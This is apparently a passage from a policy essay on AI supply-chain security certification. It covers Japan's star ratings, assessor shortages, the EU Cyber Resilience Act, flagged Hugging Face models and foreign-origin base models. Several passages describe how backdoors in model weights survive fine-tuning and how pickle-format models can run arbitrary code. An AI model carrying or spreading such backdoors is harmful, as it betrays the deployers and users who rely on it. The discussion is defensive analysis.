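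A similar problem is how often a vendor should check its own suppliers. A respondent called ★4's yearly check too slow for fast-changing cloud services and suggested quarterly checks for the most important suppliers, half-yearly checks for the next group and yearly checks for the rest. METI answered that a yearly check was the minimum for every company and that companies could do more. A fine-tuning firm that changes its base model twice a year should check the new model's developer each time, regardless of its regular schedule.

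### Paying for assessments

Little is known about what Japan's star ratings will cost. For ★4, METI's draft allows one or two days each for the document check, the site visit and the technical test, a total of three to six days excluding preparation and report writing. The company's own work probably costs more than the assessor's. According to one respondent, small firms in METI's trial could not complete the self-assessment alone and needed two or three days of an expert's help. The Japan Foreign Trade Council asked for published ranges of cost and time so that companies could budget.

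Customers gain much of the benefit, so they should bear some of the cost. In the earlier example, a $30,000 assessment shared among forty customers costs each $750, less than the $1,000 each gains. The vendor could add this to its prices, but a small vendor may not dare to charge a large customer more. The Japan Foreign Trade Council wanted the scheme's rules to state that a buyer may not refuse to discuss costs without good reason, or threaten to end the contract over them. METI has published examples to help the two sides negotiate.

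Subsidies make the most sense for a small vendor's first assessment, when the vendor has to write its procedures and may not yet have many customers to spread the cost across. Singapore already subsidises first certificates. A permanent subsidy would be harder to justify, partly because assessors could raise their fees to absorb it. Governments could also pay for things every vendor needs, such as templates for data manifests and free tools for signing models.

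Duplicate questionnaires also take up vendors' time. If each takes a day to fill in, forty would take one employee at the fine-tuning firm about two months. The Japan Foreign Trade Council asked the government to tell buyers that they should normally use METI's questions. One company behind the Council's comments already sends a yearly questionnaire to its several hundred affiliates. It would like to match that questionnaire to the ★3 requirements item by item, so that one set of answers serves both purposes. An AI module should also have a standard set of questions, and buyers should add only those that concern their own use, such as how the model behaves on hospital bookings.

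### Finding assessors who know AI

Respondents to METI's consultation worried that there would not be enough qualified people even for ordinary security. METI counted 569 separate comments, 41 of them about experts and assessors. A company that supports small firms wrote that experts at the required level are scarce outside the cities and that most of its clients have no full-time IT employee. METI replied that experts could give advice and confirmation online.

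These comments were not about AI, but people who understand both security audits and model training are surely even scarcer. A scheme could manage with few of them if ordinary assessors checked accounts, backups and keys, and a small central team of specialists examined training records remotely. If 500 vendors sought tier 2 or 3, and each needed four days of a specialist's time a year, the total would be 2,000 days, or the work of about ten full-time specialists. A country could probably find ten such people, but hardly enough to put one in every assessment firm.

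Reusing existing evidence would save more time. One respondent proposed that METI accept established ISO 27001 certification bodies as ★4 assessors through a simplified procedure, since they already employ qualified staff and know their clients' systems. Another asked METI to accept security tests that cloud providers had already commissioned for other schemes. Both ideas are sensible for general security but would not help much with AI, because an ISO 27001 auditor may have no experience with model training.

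### Recognition between countries

The booking company's suppliers may well be in four countries. If each country has its own AI module, the fine-tuning firm could need four assessments to sell the same model. METI is studying possible mutual recognition between its stars and Britain's Cyber Essentials. The Japan Foreign Trade Council warned that a purely domestic scheme would be of little use when dealing with foreign companies, and asked whether foreign suppliers to Japanese companies could obtain ★3.

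Recognising whole certificates is difficult because the schemes differ in what they require, who checks it and how long the result lasts. ★3 includes organisational requirements, such as a written security policy, that are not among the five Cyber Essentials controls. If Japan treated the two schemes as equal, British firms would have to do less than Japanese firms to earn the same rating. Recognising individual controls would be fairer. A British firm could reuse its evidence on firewalls and updates, and an assessor would check only the remaining requirements.

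AI modules could be easier to align across countries than general ratings, because most countries have not written their modules yet. If they all started from ETSI's standard, every country could accept the same signed checkpoint or data manifest. But shared requirements would not be enough if some countries checked them less strictly. If one country accepted a vendor's self-assessment and another sent an assessor, careless vendors would apply in the first country and use the result in the second. Countries should therefore recognise each other's results only at tiers where their checks are equally strict, and should let each other repeat a few assessments to confirm this.

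## What can a scheme do about components that have no vendor to certify?

A buyer can write a required tier into a contract, but much of an AI system is downloaded for free from people who have signed no contract with the buyer. The booking company pays its cloud host and the fine-tuning firm, but not the suppliers of the gateway library or the base model, whose licences very probably disclaim all liability. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes "no warranties, no liabilities" as a founding principle of open source.

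An open-source library usually has maintainers who fix faults, but they may be volunteers with no money for an assessor and no reason to want a certificate. An open-weight model often comes from a large company, but that company owes nothing to people who use the model for free and can't recall the copies they have downloaded. A derived model, made by fine-tuning or compressing another model, may come from someone known only by a username, and its users also depend on everyone who worked on the models it was derived from.

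Users of free components warn each other about security problems. When attackers released versions of Ultralytics, an image-analysis library, that secretly mined cryptocurrency, developers investigated in a public thread with more than 150 interactions. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) describe the attack in *What Can We Learn From Developer-Reported Security Issues and Solutions of AI Projects?*, and note that formal vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days to publish a flaw. They collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, and in the 753 they analysed, problems with models and data often had no concrete fix. Users of a faulty model may not be able to install a corrected version, as they could with a library, until somebody trains one.

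### How widely developers use flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), the same researchers studied what happens after a scanner warns about a model. They began with a public database from the security company Protect AI, which supplies some of the warnings on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with a reported security problem. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find both the applications that named these models and the models derived from them.

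| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

About 22% of the flagged models appeared in public code. Some programs that mention a model may never have loaded it, and a model can be flagged even when nobody meant harm. The model with the most mentions is a test file from Hugging Face itself, and the list also includes Ultralytics' own YOLO11. However, the search missed all private code and any program that assembles a model's name while it runs.

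The researchers then examined how programs load these models in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and looked for recurring patterns around the model's name. No pattern included a check of the model's hash or origin. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the conditions for its reported flaw.

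Of these, 533 involved files that can run code when a program opens them. In 272 cases, the developer had used a loading function with no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had omitted or turned off an available safeguard. Telling developers to use the safeguards would fix only about half of these cases, and the rest need safer loading functions.

### How a base model's flaw reaches its descendants

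A derived model can inherit a flaw through its files or its weights. The researchers' main example of a flaw inherited through files is distilbert-student, which judges the tone of a text and has more than 655,000 downloads. A scanner flagged the model's pickle file because the file could run arbitrary code. Developers have fine-tuned the model into 24 others, only four of which switched to the safer safetensors format. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24, but several had triggered warnings.

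The other 20 do not necessarily contain harmful code. A fine-tuning program normally loads the weights and writes them to a new file without copying any code from the old one. But that code may already have run on the fine-tuner's computer, and some applications load the original file as well.

Of the 419 derived models, 43 (about 10%) had flags of their own. Protect AI had scanned at least 1.4 million model repositories by April 2025, so at most about 1.2% of them had flags. A model seems more likely to have flags if a related model does, though a shared file format may explain much of this.

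A backdoor in the weights can also survive fine-tuning, which repeatedly measures the model's errors on new examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so these adjustments do not target it. The fine-tuning firm's conversations would teach the model about appointments but might leave its reaction to "blue heron" intact. A backdoor may still fade as the weights change for other reasons, as one partly did in the experiment with Swedish traffic signs. If the firm trains an adapter, the base model's weights do not change.

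The derived model also has a new name and a new hash, so a list of known harmful files will not include it. Publishers can name the base model on the download page, but a buyer has to trust that they did so honestly.

### Making the integrator answerable

A scheme can make the company that builds a free component into its product responsible for it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does this by including free components in its duty of care over outside components. It suggests four checks: looking for a CE mark, seeing whether the component receives regular security updates, searching vulnerability databases, and running additional tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must fix it in its own product and tell the maintainer. Where appropriate, it should also share the fix, which helps the component's other users.

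A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises the European Commission's July 2026 guidance in *New Guidance Clarifies Scope, Reporting and Product Requirements for Manufacturers*. Under that guidance, the manufacturer is responsible for its own product and does not have to make each free component comply separately.

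This puts the responsibility on a company that has customers and revenue, but that company can fix only the flaws it finds. The first three checks suit libraries much better than models, which rarely carry a CE mark or receive security updates. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that models lack the machine-readable vulnerability records that exist for software. The remaining check is testing, which can miss a backdoor. The Act's ban on selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" does not solve this because, as *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) notes, it is a minimum standard against known flaws and not a guarantee of security.

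The Act also does not cover companies that download a model for their own use, because they do not supply a product to anyone. A rating scheme could cover them by requiring every rated company to name an employee responsible for each open-weight model and each library it chose directly, and to record the file's source, its hash and the tests run on the current version. An assessor would then pick a few components and ask for their records. A firm that fine-tunes a base model would in effect become that model's vendor. Requiring the same records for every indirect dependency would be unrealistic because there can be thousands, so the company would need software to track them.

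### Duties for model hubs and package registries

Most developers download components from a few sites, so a check at one of these sites can protect many users. Hugging Face already shows warnings from Protect AI and JFrog, another security company, and PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a site that hosts software counts as a distributor, with duties such as checking for the CE mark, only if it supplies the software commercially.

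The main weakness of the present system is that warnings appear only on the website, and a program can download a model by name without anybody looking at the page. For ordinary libraries, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert developers whose projects contain a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They recommend that download functions show a warning or require approval before delivering a flagged model. Many AI frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so changing these would protect users of all those frameworks.

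It would be better to require hubs to block confirmed malware and pass on warnings about everything else than to make them guarantee every file. If Hugging Face had to guarantee more than two million models, it would probably turn away small publishers and delete anything a scanner flagged, including YOLO11. Neither requirement would do much about backdoors in weights, which ordinary scanners do not detect.

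### Lighter rules for open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act creates a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward is a company, foundation or similar body that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. It must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it is involved in developing the software, it must report exploited vulnerabilities. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. It may not use the CE mark, and the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the rules.

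Like most of the Act's duties, these start in December 2027. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of its software will count as a steward for the free one. LiteLLM, which has a paid enterprise edition, would fit this description if it sold that edition in the EU. After another attack like October's, it would have to report the break-in on behalf of its free users too.

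The absence of fines is a defensible weakness, because an organisation that earns nothing from a library might stop supporting it if it could be fined. A bigger gap is that an individual who gives away software has no duties. It is also doubtful whether the category fits open-weight models, because the Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, and many developers publish a model's weights without the code and data used to train it. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to a paid service might even count as a manufacturer, if weights are software. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) records that the Commission hoped to publish guidance by the end of the year on how the Act fits with the AI Act.

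Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows for something close to a certificate for a component without a vendor. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes in which a free component's developers, its users or anyone else can have its security assessed. Companies that use the component could share the cost, or public bodies could pay. No programme exists yet, and in June 2026 the Commission was still waiting for a consultant's final report before deciding what to do next.

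Open-source organisations disagree about how such programmes should work. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), published by the Eclipse Foundation, presents them as a way to fund projects over the long term and make manufacturers' checks easier. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, warns that programmes based on self-attestation could upset the balance Article 25 is meant to strike. OpenSSF wants participation to remain voluntary for projects and to create no new liability for them.

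Neag's concern is reasonable. If manufacturers refused any library without a signed statement from its maintainers, volunteers would be doing unpaid paperwork for profitable companies. An outside assessment paid for by the library's users avoids this and is better evidence than a maintainer's statement. However, like any product test, it would soon be out of date.

### Automatic scores

Software can also score a component without help from its maintainers. SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain* reports that Endor Labs, a security company, sells scores that rate Hugging Face models on security, development activity, popularity and quality. Endor's scanner looks for problems in the weights and for malicious code or suspicious links in the accompanying examples. George Apostolopoulos, an engineer at the company, considers deliberately malicious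 models the main danger and thinks buyers should primarily watch for models with a poor reputation.

Scoring takes little enough effort to cover thousands of components, which no assessor could examine one by one. But reputation is weak evidence about a particular file. The flagged distilbert-student has hundreds of thousands of downloads, and LiteLLM was popular and under active development both times attackers published malware in its name. A careful new project, on the other hand, would score badly for popularity. Scores are therefore more useful for deciding which components to examine first than which to accept. Apostolopoulos also advises buyers to verify a model for themselves.

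### Models from foreign developers

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so a buyer who wants a free base model has to decide whether the developer's country matters. Congress has already made that decision for some US government buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence law for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. The law also orders the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act leaves member states free to restrict suppliers on non-technical grounds if they comply with other EU law.

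The main argument for excluding models from hostile countries is that no available test can rule out every backdoor. A ban is also easier to apply than a test. Governments are the attackers most likely to want a backdoor, and they may be able to force companies in their territory to cooperate, however honest the engineers are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 models from a hostile country had a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 from elsewhere, and that a test caught 80% of backdoors without false alarms. A model that passed the test would still have about a 1 in 500 chance of containing a backdoor if it came from the hostile country, and about 1 in 50,000 if it came from elsewhere. The test cuts the risk fivefold for both groups, but models from the hostile country remain about a hundred times more likely to have a backdoor.

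However, nobody knows the real rates, and the developer's nationality is no evidence of what is in a particular file. A criminal in any country can tamper with a copy of a Chinese or American model. A ban can also be hard to enforce on derived models. If an American firm fine-tunes a Chinese model and publishes it under a new name, the buyer may not know where the base model came from.

The risk also depends on how the buyer uses the model. Sending messages to a service in China gives them to its operator, but a buyer who downloads the weights can run them on a machine with no internet connection, where even a backdoored model cannot send data out. The same defence law orders the Pentagon to develop such isolated environments for AI experiments. Isolation protects against a bad model from any country, but only while the model and its output stay isolated. The booking assistant has to answer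 patients and change the calendar, and a model that writes software can put a flaw into code that later runs elsewhere.

A buyer that avoids Chinese models may have to accept a weaker model or rent one whose weights it cannot inspect. A government cannot switch off weights that a buyer has already downloaded, but foreign customers who rent an American model could lose access to it for political reasons. At one point in 2026, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic took two of its models offline to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals.

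Exclusion makes sense for armed forces and intelligence agencies, because a foreign government has a strong reason to target them and a single backdoor could get people killed. The booking company would probably benefit more from testing the finished assistant, blocking its internet access and limiting its calendar permissions. A rating scheme can serve both kinds of buyer by recording the base model's country of origin separately from the test results. A military buyer could then reject a model because of its origin even if it passed every test, while the booking company could accept the same model based on its test results.
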